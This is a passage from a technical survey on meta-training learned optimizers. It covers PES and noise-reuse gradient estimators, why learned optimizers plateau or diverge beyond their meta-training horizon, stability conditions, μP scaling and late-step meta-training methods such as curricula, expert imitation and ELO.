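On average, PES gives the gradient of a smoothed objective, $\mathbb{E}[L(\theta+\epsilon_1,\dots,\theta+\epsilon_J)]$, in which every segment has its own normally distributed perturbation. This equals the gradient of $L$ itself only in special cases. Vicol and colleagues prove that the two are equal if $L$ is quadratic in the copies of $\theta$, because the even terms cancel within each pair of particles and only the linear term remains. A cubic term would not cancel, so for $L=\theta^3$ the smoothed slope is $3\theta^2+3\sigma^2$ instead of $3\theta^2$.

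The condition applies to the score as a function of $\theta$, so a quadratic inner loss does not guarantee it. Even with a quadratic inner loss, the final loss is a polynomial of very high degree in the learning rate. For learning rates and learned optimizers, PES is therefore unbiased only for the smoothed objective. This is usually the better objective for the outer loop anyway, because the original can be very jagged.

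### Does the failure go away?

The influence-balancing task, built so that short segments give a gradient with the wrong sign, meets the quadratic condition exactly. Vicol and colleagues started $\theta$ at 0.5 and used plain gradient descent as the outer optimizer. With 1,000 particles, PES followed almost the same path as the exact gradient computed forwards through the run. This shows that the bias is gone, but a test with so many particles is little evidence about efficiency, and they did not intend it as a comparison of compute.

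Vicol and colleagues ran a more realistic test by tuning the two-parameter learning-rate schedule that Wu and colleagues had fitted on MNIST. Inner runs lasted $T=5{,}000$ steps, split into segments of $K=10$ or $K=100$ steps, and the score was the sum of the training losses. Truncated ES settled in a poor region of the parameter space, whereas PES reached the right one. Both methods used the same objective, perturbation size and number of particles (1,000), and Vicol and colleagues tuned the outer learning rate separately for each. The difference is therefore probably due to how the estimators treat earlier segments. PES also succeeded when the score was validation accuracy, which has no useful derivative.

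Even with short segments, each update takes a lot of computation. With 1,000 particles and $K=10$, one update uses 10,000 inner steps, as many as two complete 5,000-step runs. But the particles can run in parallel, so each update requires only 10 consecutive steps instead of 5,000.

One PES experiment used the learned optimizer architecture from Metz and colleagues' 2019 work to train a small network on CIFAR-10, with $T=1{,}000$ and $K=4$. PES reached lower average training losses than truncated ES, and its results varied less between random initializations of the optimizer. Metz and colleagues had instead lengthened the segments to deal with truncation.

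A small artificial problem separates the effects of truncation bias from those of the jagged loss surface that makes gradients through long unrolls explode. The inner loss has two weights and many local minima, and the outer loop tunes the first and last learning rates of a 100-step run. Exact forward gradients got stuck on the jagged surface. Truncated ES got further because it smooths the surface, but it was still biased. PES smooths the surface without truncation bias, and it found a much better schedule than either.

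Truncation can also mislead an outer loop that tunes regularization, whose effect often appears late in training. When Vicol and colleagues tuned a weight penalty for linear regression using one-step segments, PES reached the best value from every starting point they tried.

### Noise, storage and moving settings

How noisy PES is depends on how the gradients of different segments are related. Let $P$ be the number of outer parameters, and add up one pair's estimates over a whole run. The variance can then be measured relative to the squared length of the true gradient. In a simplified case where each segment affects only its own loss, Vicol and colleagues derive

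$$\frac{P}{2}+\frac{P}{2J}+1\quad\text{(identical gradients)},\qquad \frac{PJ}{2}+\frac{P}{2}+J\quad\text{(independent gradients)}.$$

With one segment, both equal $P+1$. As the number of segments $J$ grows, the first falls to about half that value and the second grows in proportion to $J$. For an optimizer with 1,762 parameters and 250 segments, the second is about 126 times its one-segment value, so the outer loop would need about 126 times as many particles for the same precision.

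Real problems lie in between. Vicol and colleagues measured the variance for a tiny recurrent network on 10,000 characters of English text, which they split into 1 to 10,000 segments. As the number of segments increased, the variance first fell and then grew linearly.

If the loss is differentiable, ordinary backpropagation can remove part of this noise. It computes how the latest segment's copy of $\theta$ affects that segment's loss, so PES only has to estimate the effects of earlier copies. In the same kind of test, this cut the variance by a factor of 10 to 100 with the same number of particles. The combined method requires one extra, unperturbed particle and enough memory to backpropagate through $K$ steps.

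PES must also store each particle's weights, optimizer statistics and accumulated perturbation between updates, whereas truncated ES carries forward only the shared state. For $N$ particles, an inner state of size $S$ and a perturbation of size $P$, this takes $N(S+P)$ memory, regardless of the length of the run. For a learned optimizer, the accumulated perturbation is usually small compared with the network, but 1,000 particles still require storing 1,000 sets of network weights and optimizer statistics.

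The remaining error is hysteresis, which arises because the outer loop changes $\theta$ after every segment, while the derivation assumes that all copies of $\theta$ have the same value. By segment 100, a particle has gone through 99 segments under older values of $\theta$, and its accumulated perturbations were made around those values. PES is strictly unbiased only if $\theta$ stays fixed until the run ends, and Vicol and colleagues held it fixed when they measured variance.

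### One perturbation for the whole run

Two papers independently proposed a simpler method, which draws one perturbation per particle at the start of a run and keeps it until the end. Li, Harrison and colleagues (2023) call it noise-reuse ES in *Variance-Reduced Gradient Estimation via Noise-Reuse in Online Evolution Strategies*. Vicol, Kolter and Swersky (2023) call their version ES-Single in *Low-Variance Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with ES-Single*.

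With a single perturbation $\epsilon$, the estimate for segment $j$ is $\epsilon L_j/\sigma^2$, and these sum to the ordinary full-run ES estimate. The method therefore computes the full-run estimate one segment at a time, with no truncation bias and no need for an accumulator. In the two-segment example, the second draw always equals the first, so the estimates are always 1 and −2. With normally distributed perturbations, some noise remains because their size varies.

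Li and colleagues compare all methods that redraw the perturbation at some fixed interval, from every segment, as in PES, to once per run. They assume that the loss difference within a pair is linear in the perturbations, which holds for quadratic losses. If $g_{ij}$ is the derivative of $L_j$ with respect to copy $i$, redrawing in every segment adds

$$\frac{P}{2}\sum_{i\le j}\sum_{i'\le j}\|g_{ij}-g_{i'j}\|^2$$

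to the variance of segment $j$'s estimate. Keeping one perturbation removes this term. In the second segment of the example, where the derivatives are −3 and 1, normal perturbations give a variance of 24 with PES and 8 with noise reuse. The extra noise is largest when early and late copies of $\theta$ have opposite effects, and those are the cases in which truncation does most harm.

The ES-Single experiments seem to contradict this theorem because the two papers measure different variances. Li and colleagues measure the variance of the estimate from one segment at a random point in the run, while Vicol and colleagues sum one particle's estimates over the whole run. On text, Vicol and colleagues found that ES-Single had the same variance for any number of segments, and that PES had slightly less variance than ES-Single with 10 to 100 segments. Fresh perturbations make each segment's estimate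 noisier, but they also make the errors of different segments less alike, so the errors partly cancel in the sum. This is why, in the simplified case with identical gradients, PES has about half the variance of ES-Single, whose variance is always $P+1$.

Using a single perturbation has a clear advantage when there are many segments. In the influence balancing task, the inner run never ends, so PES never resets its accumulators, and it became unstable with fewer than the original 1,000 particles. ES-Single worked with 4. The 2023 paper also trained a learned optimizer with $T=5{,}000$ and $K=10$, which gives 500 segments. Truncated ES failed because of its bias and PES did poorly because of its variance, while ES-Single did much better than both. Removing truncation bias is therefore not always enough to make outer training work, and PES failing in an experiment doesn't rule out truncation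 bias as the original problem.

Li and colleagues found a similar but smaller gap with 1,000-step runs on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. Each update used only 200 inner steps across all particles. PES took about 5 times as long as noise reuse, and full-run ES about 9 times as long, to reach a loss that noise reuse reached early in outer training. Truncated ES never reached it. Full-run ES has no hysteresis but was still slower than PES and noise reuse, so in this experiment the benefit of frequent updates outweighed the error from changing $\theta$ during a run. The paper's theory ignores hysteresis.

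Li and colleagues also argue that noise reuse often has lower variance than full-run ES for the same compute, because many particles at random points in the run sample more perturbations. Their proof requires the derivatives of different segments' losses to point in broadly similar directions. They expect this in practice, but it fails when a change to $\theta$ lowers early losses but raises later ones, or the reverse. In the two-segment example, the total derivatives of the two losses are 1 and −2, and noise reuse has about 7 times the variance of full-run ES, though it would still allow faster updates.

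Noise reuse, with one perturbation per run, can also smooth the objective far more than PES at the same nominal $\sigma$, so $\sigma$ may need retuning when switching methods. Suppose the score depends only on the average of $\theta$ over the run, as progress in a shallow direction roughly depends on the average learning rate. With PES, independent perturbations mostly cancel in that average, leaving a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{J}$, or about $\sigma/16$ for 250 segments, compared with $\sigma$ for noise reuse.

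### What recent optimizers use

The successors have not replaced PES in recent work on learned optimizers. Celo2 and the optimizers that Huang and colleagues trained in 2026 were both trained using PES with 50-step segments, whereas the earlier VeLO was trained using full-run ES. Huang and colleagues sometimes resume a run from a stored state, and they store the PES state with it to keep the estimates unbiased.

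The extra noise of PES may matter little for Celo2. Its inner runs last 100 to 2,000 steps, or 2 to 40 segments, well below the hundreds at which PES struggled in the ES-Single experiments. Moudgil and colleagues do not test this, and longer runs with the same segment length would bring the number of segments closer to that range.

PES estimates a sum that ends at the last scored step, $H$, so it can take later steps into account only if the runs are longer. Celo2's update rule, for example, was learned only from losses up to step 2,000. Wu and colleagues used exact gradients to optimize a schedule for 100 steps of MNIST training, and it still did badly on long runs. PES on 100-step runs could at best have found the same schedule.

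## Learned optimizers run past their training horizon

Researchers who have run learned optimizers for more steps than in any meta-training run report three problems. The loss may plateau, falling early and then staying level. It may drift slowly back up over thousands of steps. Or it may diverge, rising so sharply that training fails.

### A small network for every weight

Several of these tests use the same architecture, which Harrison, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein describe in *A Closer Look at Learned Optimization* (2022). It is a neural network with two hidden layers of four units each and 197 parameters. At every training step, the optimizer applies this network separately to each weight of the model, using the same $\theta$ for all of them.

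The network's inputs are the weight's current value, its gradient, running averages of past gradients over several timescales, running averages of the gradient's size, and an encoding of the step number. Some further inputs summarize the whole weight matrix, and only through these can one weight's update depend on the others. The network has two outputs, a direction $d$ and a magnitude $m$, which give the update

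$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \lambda_1\, d\, e^{\lambda_2 m},\qquad \lambda_1=\lambda_2=0.001.$$

The exponential is always positive, so only the sign of $d$ determines whether the weight goes up or down. The small constants keep the first updates small. With $d=1$ and $m=0$, for example, the weight moves by 0.001. The constants also limit the effect of $m$ on the step size. To double the step through $m$ alone, $m$ would have to be about 693.

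Nothing in this formula makes the steps shrink as training converges. According to Moudgil and colleagues, optimizers of this type also divide each input feature by its typical size across the weight matrix, so if every gradient in a matrix becomes a hundred times smaller, the normalized gradient inputs stay the same. The step size can therefore decay only in response to the step number or to changes in the pattern of the features, and meta-training fitted the optimizer's response to these only up to step $H$.

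*VeLO* (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) adds a second level. For each weight matrix, a recurrent network with 512 units sets the parameters of the small network that updates the matrix. *Celo* (2025) describes this as blending several small networks from a fixed bank. The recurrent network takes as input statistics of the matrix, the current training loss and the fraction of the run completed, so the user must state the run length at the start. In runs of 1,000 to 10,000 steps, VeLO's loss fell sharply just before the stated end. Its step sizes rose at the start and decayed later, without a programmed schedule.

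### From early failures to 50,000-step runs

The first neural optimizers had trouble with long runs. In 2016, Andrychowicz and colleagues used a recurrent network to compute the updates. *Learned Optimizers that Scale and Generalize* (Wichrowska and colleagues, 2017) reported that such optimizers worked on the problems used in meta-training but did not scale well to longer runs. *Learning Gradient Descent: Better Generalization and Longer Horizons* (Lv, Jiang and Li, 2017) worked on the same weakness. Harrison and colleagues cite it, among other papers, for the observation that learned optimizers often diverge beyond their training length.

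Wichrowska and colleagues meta-trained their own optimizer on problems that included no neural networks. It still trained a neural network about as well as Adam did, even past the number of steps used in meta-training. On ImageNet, a large image dataset, it matched the best tuned optimizers early on, but its training loss later rose.

In 2019, Metz and colleagues meta-trained an optimizer on runs of 10,000 steps and then let it continue to 100,000. Training and test loss both stayed about level after that point. Unlike a hand-designed optimizer, it never fully minimized the training loss, and they credit this for the steady test performance. Their meta-objective was validation loss, so by that standard the plateau may have done little harm.

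VeLO's outer loop used full-run ES, so truncation bias can't explain VeLO's failures. Meta-training used runs of up to 20,000 steps, followed by fine-tuning on runs of up to 200,000. VeLO's results relative to hand-designed optimizers began to worsen before that limit. On a task of predicting crystal energies, 46,000 steps with VeLO beat 184,000 with the tuned baseline, and VeLO kept a large advantage up to about 150,000 steps. In runs of 200,000 steps or more, it fell behind the baseline and also got worse in absolute terms. Meta-training on runs of up to 200,000 steps therefore doesn't guarantee good performance near that length. One possible reason is that meta-training sampled quick tasks more often than slow ones. In another experiment, Metz and colleagues enlarged the batches to fit a long training job within VeLO's step budget.

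More recent optimizers can run much further past their horizon. The optimizers in *μLO* (Thérien, Joseph and colleagues, 2024) were meta-trained on runs of 1,000 steps and made steady progress for 25,000. Celo2, whose step size is tuned by hand, was meta-trained on runs of 2,000 steps and worked for 50,000. Its predecessor Celo had learned a step-size schedule along with the update rule, which Moudgil and colleagues blame for its failure on large tasks.

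In July 2026, Huang and colleagues still described learned optimizers as often unable to compete with hand-designed ones. They changed Celo2's meta-training by replaying stored states from late in training and adding guidance from an expert optimizer. The resulting optimizer beat well-tuned AdamW on every task they tried, including ImageNet runs of 50,000 steps. It also beat Muon on language models with 30 and 124 million parameters, but Muon was better at 1.3 billion. All the optimizers in these comparisons used a conventional cosine schedule with a tuned learning rate. The best current designs can thus keep working far beyond the run lengths used in meta-training, but with a step-size schedule supplied by engineers.

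### Tests that change only the length

Longer runs usually also involve larger models and new data, so they may fail for reasons that have little to do with length. For example, VeLO often diverged on a language model with 100 million parameters. Metz and colleagues traced this to activations, the values passed between layers, which grew until they caused numerical errors. A little weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, fixed the problem. They thought it likely arose because the experiments were much larger than VeLO's meta-training tasks.

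The success of Celo2 is just as hard to attribute. Its 50,000-step test used a vision transformer on ImageNet, whereas its meta-training tasks were small networks classifying images of 8 by 8 pixels. Only a few tests keep the task from meta-training and extend the run:

| Optimizer and task | Meta-training run | Test run | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 optimizer, convolutional network | 10,000 | 100,000 | Plateau |
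| 197-parameter network, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 | 2,000 | Longer than 2,000 | Divergence |
| The same with Harrison and colleagues' changes | 2,000 | Almost 100 times longer | Stable |
| Per-weight network, ImageNet classifier of width 128 | 1,000 | 5,000 | Divergence after about 1,000 |
| Per-weight network with μLO's scaling, same classifier | 1,000 | 5,000 | Divergence |
| The same, meta-trained on three widths, classifier of width 1,024 | 1,000 | 25,000 | Steady progress |

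(Width is the number of units in a hidden layer, and the μLO tests used a per-weight network with 32 units per layer instead of four.)

Running a learned optimizer past its meta-training horizon can by itself cause divergence, sometimes almost immediately. But optimizers with similar architectures and equally short meta-training runs can remain stable many times longer, so the short horizon can't fully explain the divergence.

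Another experiment with VeLO comes closer to isolating a cause. On 620 tasks, Metz and colleagues split 20,000 training steps, a total within VeLO's trained range, between two consecutive runs and compared several ways of starting the second. In one version, VeLO kept its internal state and the step counter continued past the run length VeLO was originally given, so the fraction of training completed rose above 1, which never happened in meta-training. This version had the worst final loss of all the methods on 52% of tasks. In the examples they inspected, the loss tended to diverge slowly, which is the drift described above.

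In another version, VeLO also kept its internal state but received the new total length, which put the fraction back below 1. This was the best way to continue on 49% of tasks. Both versions resumed from the same weights and internal state and differed only in this fraction, so an input outside its trained range was enough to worsen performance, even though the number of steps was within the range seen in training.

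Resetting the internal state completely was the second-worst method. It often caused a large spike in the loss, followed by a slow and partial recovery. In meta-training, a fresh internal state had always come with fresh random weights, so meta-training had not covered a fresh state combined with a trained model either.

### How small errors add up

Huang and colleagues describe long-run failure as the accumulation of update errors. Let $e_n$ be the error in the update at step $n$ and $w^*_m$ the weights that an ideal optimizer would have reached by step $m$. Then

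$$w_m-w_m^*\approx\sum_{n=0}^{m-1}Q_{n,m}\,e_n,$$

where $Q_{n,m}$ carries an error from step $n$ forward to step $m$. It plays the same role as the matrix product that makes meta-gradients explode, except that the learned rule now determines the factors.

Suppose that an optimizer makes the same error of 0.001 at every step along one direction, and that each later step multiplies the accumulated error by a constant factor:

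| Factor per step | Error after 2,000 steps | Error after 20,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 2 | 20 |
| 1.001 | 6.4 | 4.8 × 10⁸ |

A factor below 1 limits the error, which corresponds to a plateau. With a factor of exactly 1, as in a flat direction of the loss, the error drifts. Such directions were common in the small network that Belrose and Scherlis analysed. The drift would be slower if the errors varied randomly in sign, because they would partly cancel. A factor slightly above 1 leads to divergence, but after 2,000 steps the divergence looks much like drift.

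The loss can become nearly level because the step size never decays, as in the steep direction of the two-direction bowl, or because it shrinks too early, as in the greedy schedule. A simple way to distinguish the two would be to reduce the step size by hand late in the run. If the loss then dropped quickly, the steps had been too large.

Inputs outside their trained range can also make the errors larger. Huang and colleagues note that the small per-weight network uses ReLUs, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. Far outside the trained range, such a network's output generally keeps changing in proportion to its input, so the architecture does not bound $d$. VeLO's clock shows that such input shifts can matter, though VeLO has a different architecture and a recurrent state that may amplify the problem.

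A runaway recurrent state is less likely to explain why the 197-parameter optimizer diverges, because its only memory is a set of running averages, which cannot grow on their own. Harrison and colleagues point out that for an optimizer with more general memory, the hidden state and the model's weights need to be analyzed together because they can destabilize each other.

### Eigenvalues and a hand-designed descent term

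To find out when a learned rule is stable, Harrison and colleagues return to the noisy quadratic model and replace the neural optimizer with a matrix $P$. The gradient is $g_t=C(w_t-c_t)$, where $C$ holds the curvatures and $c_t$ is the random position of the minimum on the current batch. The outer loop learns $P$, and a hand-designed term adds plain gradient descent with rate $\alpha$:

$$w_{t+1}=w_t-(\alpha I+P)\,g_t=G\,w_t+(I-G)\,c_t,\qquad G=I-(\alpha I+P)C.$$

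On average, the weights after $t$ steps are $G^t w_0$. $G$ multiplies each of its eigenvectors by a number, the corresponding eigenvalue. If every eigenvalue has an absolute value below 1, training is stable. If any has an absolute value above 1, the expected loss grows without limit as the run lengthens.

For a symmetric $P$, Harrison and colleagues prove that no eigenvalue of $G$ has an absolute value above 1 if

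$$\lambda_{\min}(P)\ge-\alpha\qquad\text{and}\qquad\lambda_{\max}(P)\le\frac{2}{\lambda_{\max}(C)}-\alpha,$$

where $\lambda_{\min}$ and $\lambda_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest eigenvalues. The lower bound prevents the combined rule from moving uphill, and the upper bound prevents it from overshooting.

Without the hand-designed term, even a slight uphill tendency breaks the lower bound. In a direction with curvature 1 where $P$ has an eigenvalue of −0.001, each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1.001. Ignoring noise, a starting distance of 0.01 adds less than 0.003 to the loss at step 2,000, so an outer loop with $H=2{,}000$ gets almost no training signal to correct the growth. By step 10,000, the same direction adds about 24,000. Adding gradient descent with $\alpha=0.002$ changes the factor to 0.999, so the distance shrinks.

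The hand-designed term also makes outer training easier, because it helps prevent the unstable eigenvalues that make meta-gradients explode. In a test on 50-step quadratic runs, a good choice of $\alpha$ led to a nearly optimal rule in under 1,000 outer steps, while poor choices sometimes needed 100 times as many or failed entirely. However, $\alpha$ takes up part of the largest safe step, which leaves less room below the upper bound.

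Harrison and colleagues then built these ideas into the 197-parameter optimizer and called the result STAR. Its update is

$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\lambda_1 e^{\lambda_2 m_g}\,q_t-\lambda_3\,\frac{d}{v_t}\,e^{\lambda_4 m_b}.$$

Here $q_t$ is a hand-designed step that combines Adam with momentum over several timescales, and $v_t$ is a running estimate of the gradient's size. The network controls the length of the hand-designed step through the extra output $m_g$, but can't reverse its direction. It could in principle reduce the step by cancelling it with $d$, but any small error in $d$ would leave an unwanted remainder.

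Two more changes address overshooting. The first is strong weight decay on the learned part of $\theta$ during outer training, which keeps its updates small. The second is dividing $d$ by $v_t$, which approximates a preconditioner. In the quadratic model, this preconditioner relaxes the upper bound from $2/\lambda_{\max}(C)-\alpha$ to $2/\sqrt{\lambda_{\max}(C)}-\alpha$. If the largest curvature is 100, the first term of the bound rises from 0.02 to 0.2.

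STAR remained stable after the 2,000 training steps without losing performance within them. After being meta-trained on one small Fashion-MNIST network, it also trained four new kinds of model on which the original optimizer diverged. One was a transformer with 175 times as many parameters as that network, trained for five times as many steps as in meta-training. STAR's success on these new models depended on choosing a suitable amount of weight decay.

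The main comparison makes all the changes at once, so it does not show how much of the stability comes from the descent term. The theory also treats $P$ and $C$ as fixed, but a neural optimizer's response changes with its inputs. Real networks often train close to the upper limit of stability, which Harrison and colleagues consider unlikely in the quadratic model. The eigenvalue conditions explain how a defect can stay hidden for 2,000 steps and then ruin a longer run, but they don't guarantee stability on a real network.

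### What μLO's long runs imply

Thérien and colleagues changed the parameterization, the rule that sets how initial weights, layer outputs and updates scale with a layer's width. They kept the length of the meta-training runs and the design of the per-weight network the same. They used the maximal update parameterization (μP), which lets engineers tune Adam on a narrow network and reuse the settings on a wide one.

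A unit in a hidden layer adds up signals from all $n$ units in the layer below. If each signal is about 1 and every incoming weight moves by 0.001 in the same direction, the sum changes by 0.13 when $n=128$ and by 1.02 when $n=1{,}024$. Under μP, the optimizer divides updates to hidden-layer weights by $n$, which removes this dependence on width. μP also divides the network's final outputs by $n$.

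With the standard parameterization, Thérien and colleagues saw the inputs to hidden units blow up in wider networks within the first 500 steps. The blow-up came later with learned optimizers than with Adam, perhaps because they had learned to limit it during meta-training. Growth in activations that does little harm over 1,000 steps could do serious harm over 25,000. Some failures that look like short-horizon problems may therefore be scaling problems that only become visible later in training.

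The 25,000-step comparison supports this. Thérien and colleagues meta-trained one optimizer with the standard parameterization and one with μP, both on image classifiers of widths 128, 512 and 1,024. They then used each optimizer to train an image classifier, a vision transformer and a language model, all of width 1,024. The optimizer with the standard parameterization failed to reduce the loss on one task, was unstable on another and diverged after 8,000 steps on the third. With μP, the loss fell steadily on all three. The image classifier was one of the meta-training tasks, so its results were not affected by greater width or new data, as they are in most long tests.

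But μP was not enough by itself. The optimizer meta-trained with μP on width 128 alone diverged within 5,000 steps on a network of that width, although it worked well on much wider ones. Thérien and colleagues suggest that it had overfitted to its single task and learned updates that were too large. Meta-training on three widths removed the problem without lengthening any run. In the 2026 version of the paper, they conclude that meta-training on several widths helps with longer runs as well as larger networks.

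They also call the long-run benefit of μP purely empirical, because the theory concerns width, not training length. Each optimizer learned its rule under its own parameterization, so the comparison can't show whether μP led to a better rule or kept a similar rule stable during use.

An experiment with Celo2 separates these possibilities for a different kind of rescaling, which gives each matrix update the same overall size before applying the learning rate. On a language model with 30 million parameters, rescaling during both meta-training and use lowered the validation loss from 3.961 to 3.812. Rescaling only during use gave 3.992, slightly worse than no rescaling. The benefit depended on learning the rule under the same scaling, but the experiment tested transfer to a new task and did not vary run length.

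## Meta-training on late steps

Including later steps in meta-training can help an optimizer that fails after step 2,000 because it never trained past that point. Making every run longer from the start often doesn't work, because an untrained optimizer's errors compound until the run diverges and the meta-gradients are mostly noise. Researchers have therefore tried lengthening the runs in stages, training the optimizer to imitate hand-designed ones, and restarting runs partway through.

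### Lengthening the runs in stages

In *Training Stronger Baselines for Learning to Optimize* (2020), Chen, Zhang and colleagues meta-trained the recurrent optimizer that Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced in 2016. They meta-trained it on one small MNIST network, backpropagating through segments of 20 steps, and tested it on runs of 10,000 steps.

Chen and colleagues first fixed the run length $H$ in meta-training at 100, 200, 500 or 1,000 steps and varied the amount of meta-training. Beyond a certain point, more meta-training made the 10,000-step runs end with a higher loss or diverge. A larger $H$ made this less likely. The test used the same network as meta-training, so a change of task can't explain the decline. The result fits Wu and colleagues' warning that a short-horizon objective does more harm when the outer loop optimizes it better. Chen and colleagues call the problem truncation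 bias, but they varied $H$, not the segment length $K$.

Their remedy was a curriculum, with run lengths of 100, 200, 500, 1,000 steps and so on. At each stage they validated the optimizer at the next stage's length, so an optimizer training on 500-step runs had to perform well on 1,000-step runs. Meta-training stopped when a new stage failed to improve on the best optimizer from the stage before.

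In the published experiment, the curriculum stopped during the 1,000-step stage and kept an optimizer from the 500-step stage. Over 10,000 steps, this optimizer clearly beat a baseline trained on 1,000-step runs throughout. Longer training runs can't explain the advantage, so it must have come from something else, such as the gradual start or the early stopping. The curriculum also needed less computation. Chen and colleagues report a reduction of more than 14-fold, but 300 runs at each of the four lengths total 540,000 inner steps, about a ninth of the baseline's 5 million.

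### Copying hand-designed optimizers

Chen and colleagues' second technique was imitation. In about 30% of meta-training runs, a standard optimizer (Adam, SGD or Adagrad) trained the network, while the learned optimizer received the same gradients and proposed its own updates. The outer loop minimized the squared difference between the two sets of updates. In the remaining runs, the learned optimizer trained the network itself, and the outer loop minimized the loss as usual.

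These runs lasted only 100 steps, but the resulting optimizer converged better over 10,000 steps, including on three networks where the optimizer meta-trained on 1,000-step runs tended to diverge. Imitation can help this far past the horizon because Adam's formula stays the same throughout a run, so an optimizer that copies it early may also make reasonable updates later.

Combining the curriculum with imitation worked best. The curriculum helped more on fully connected networks, while imitation helped more on convolutional ones, which were less like the network used in meta-training.

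### How rarely meta-training reaches the last steps

The small per-weight optimizer described in the previous section comes from Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2022), in *Practical tradeoffs between memory, compute, and performance in learned optimizers*. They meta-trained it on runs of exactly 2,000 steps, so every step received the same amount of training. Later work, including Celo2, usually draws each run's length $N$ from a log-uniform distribution:

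$$p(N)=\frac{1}{N\,\ln(N_{\max}/N_{\min})}.$$

Integrating this from $n$ to $N_{\max}$ gives the chance that a run gets past step $n$:

$$\Pr(N>n)=\frac{\ln(N_{\max}/n)}{\ln(N_{\max}/N_{\min})}.$$

With lengths between 100 and 2,000, the chance of getting past step 1,800 is $\ln(2000/1800)/\ln 20$, or 3.5%. Those runs also spend few steps beyond that point, so the last 200 steps receive only about 0.5% of all inner steps:

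| Run lengths | Average length | Runs past step 1,800 | Inner steps spent on the first 200 | Inner steps spent on the last 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-uniform, 100 to 2,000 | 634 | 3.5% | 29.5% | 0.5% |
| Uniform, 100 to 2,000 | 1,050 | 10.5% | 18.8% | 1.0% |
| Always 2,000 | 2,000 | 100% | 10% | 10% |

Under log-uniform sampling, the first 200 steps get about 54 times as much training as the last 200.

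Huang and colleagues argue that this wastes compute. The optimizer learns to handle the early steps first, because fewer errors have accumulated there and the meta-gradients are cleaner. If every run still starts from random weights, most of the compute keeps going to steps the optimizer already handles well. Longer runs would not increase the compute per outer step, since each outer step processes one segment of 50 inner steps wherever it falls, but instability makes them difficult.

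### Restarting from the middle of a run

An alternative is to save the state of a run partway through and start a later run from there. Huang, Thérien and Belilovsky tried this in 2025 in *Towards Robust Unroll Generalization in Learned Optimizers*, with a method named LoLO in the workshop abstract. It saved a state from a random step of each run in a buffer, and some new runs started from a saved state. Meta-training collapsed with the buffer alone, so they also trained the learned optimizer to imitate Adam.

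The optimizer was meta-trained on runs of 1,000 steps and tested over 10,000. On a small GPT-2 language model, it reached a test loss of 4.13, compared with 4.29 for ordinary meta-training and 4.31 for AdamW. On a ResNet-18 image classifier, it reached 36.5% accuracy, compared with 33.8% for ordinary meta-training and 35.6% for AdamW. A curriculum did worse than ordinary meta-training on both tasks, with a loss of 4.44 and an accuracy of 32.0%, though it helped on a simpler network.

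The 2026 successor, Efficient Long-Horizon learning (ELO), looks for the part of the run where training goes wrong. If $\ell_n$ is the loss at step $n$, ELO computes a difficulty score

$$V_n=\max\big(0,\;V_{n-1}+\ell_n-\ell_{n-1}\big),\qquad V_0=0.$$

The score is the current loss minus the lowest loss so far in that run. If successive losses are 2.0, 1.2, 0.9, 1.0, 1.4 and 1.1, the scores are 0, 0, 0, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2, and the fifth point counts as the hardest. ELO stores the state from one segment (50 steps) before the hardest point, so that the next run passes through that point. The buffer holds only this state.

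The rule suits sudden spikes better than slow drift. If the loss rises slowly over thousands of steps, the score peaks at the end of the run, and the next run starts near the top of the rise. Storing the state with the lowest loss would start the next run at the beginning of the rise, but a short run from there might never reach the worst part.

Each new run resumes from the buffer with probability 0.8 and otherwise starts from random weights, so an average of four resumed runs follow each fresh start. The first 100 steps can make up as little as 2% of the inner steps, compared with 16% under log-uniform sampling. Some chains of resumed runs reached roughly 34,000 steps, about 17 times the standard limit of 2,000.

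### Does resuming bias the gradient?

ELO's buffer stores the full PES state as well as the network's weights. Without the accumulated perturbations, a resumed run would lose the link between earlier perturbations and later losses, and truncation bias would return.

Huang and colleagues claim that the estimate then remains unbiased. Their proof uses Vicol and colleagues' result for scores that are quadratic in the copies of $\theta$. That result does not depend on when each copy is used, so Huang and colleagues conclude that a pause between two segments does not introduce bias.

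This is correct for a simple pause with $\theta$ held fixed, but ELO differs in two ways. The outer loop changes $\theta$ after every segment, so a state at step 34,000 has been updated under at least 680 older versions of $\theta$. This is the same hysteresis that affects PES, but over a much longer run. ELO also chooses which state to keep based on losses that the stored perturbations affected. PES assumes that the perturbations are ordinary random draws, but draws selected by their results may not have the same distribution. The proof does not address this selection. The resulting bias may be small, but Huang and colleagues do not measure it.

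Noise may be a bigger practical problem. PES did poorly with 500 segments in the ES-Single experiments, and ELO's longest chains have more than that. Huang and colleagues measured highly variable meta-gradients in training without expert guidance, which they attribute to update errors that compound until the loss explodes. The accumulated perturbations may also contribute.

### Blending in an expert and withdrawing it

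To keep long runs stable, ELO lets a hand-designed expert share control of the inner run. From the current weights, the expert proposes new weights $w^{E}_{n+1}$ and the learned optimizer proposes $w^{O}_{n+1}$. The run continues from a weighted average:

$$w_{n+1}=(1-b)\,w^{E}_{n+1}+b\,w^{O}_{n+1}.$$

The blending weight $b$ rises steadily from 0 at the first outer step to 1 at the last. After 25,000 of 100,000 outer steps, for example, the expert still contributes three quarters of each update. An error in the learned update therefore moves the weights only a quarter as far as it would without blending, so errors accumulate more slowly.

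At $b=0$ the learned optimizer has no influence on the run, so the training loss contains no information about how to improve it. The outer loop therefore needs a second score, which measures how closely the learned update $\Delta^{O}$ matches the expert's update $\Delta^{E}$:

$$\ell^{\text{imit}}=0.7\left(1-\frac{\Delta^{E}\cdot\Delta^{O}}{\|\Delta^{E}\|\,\|\Delta^{O}\|}\right)+0.3\,\Big|\,\|\Delta^{E}\|-\|\Delta^{O}\|\,\Big|.$$

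The first term penalizes a difference in direction and the second a difference in length. The total score is $(1-b)\,\ell^{\text{imit}}+b\,\ell$, so the weight on imitation shrinks as the learned optimizer takes over. Scoring direction and length separately worked better than the squared difference between the updates, which Chen and colleagues had used.

Chen and colleagues had also tested mixing optimizers within a run. At each step, their scheme randomly picked either the learned optimizer or a hand-designed one, with the learned one gradually taking over. This helped, but less than imitating complete runs by the hand-designed optimizers. Chen and colleagues suspected that frequent switching broke the run into pieces too short to teach long-range behaviour. ELO blends the two updates instead of switching between them and adds an imitation score, so the earlier result doesn't transfer directly.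 But in both schemes, the learned optimizer has full control only at the very end of meta-training, so many of the late states it trains on are ones it reached with the expert's help.

### Results on 50,000-step runs

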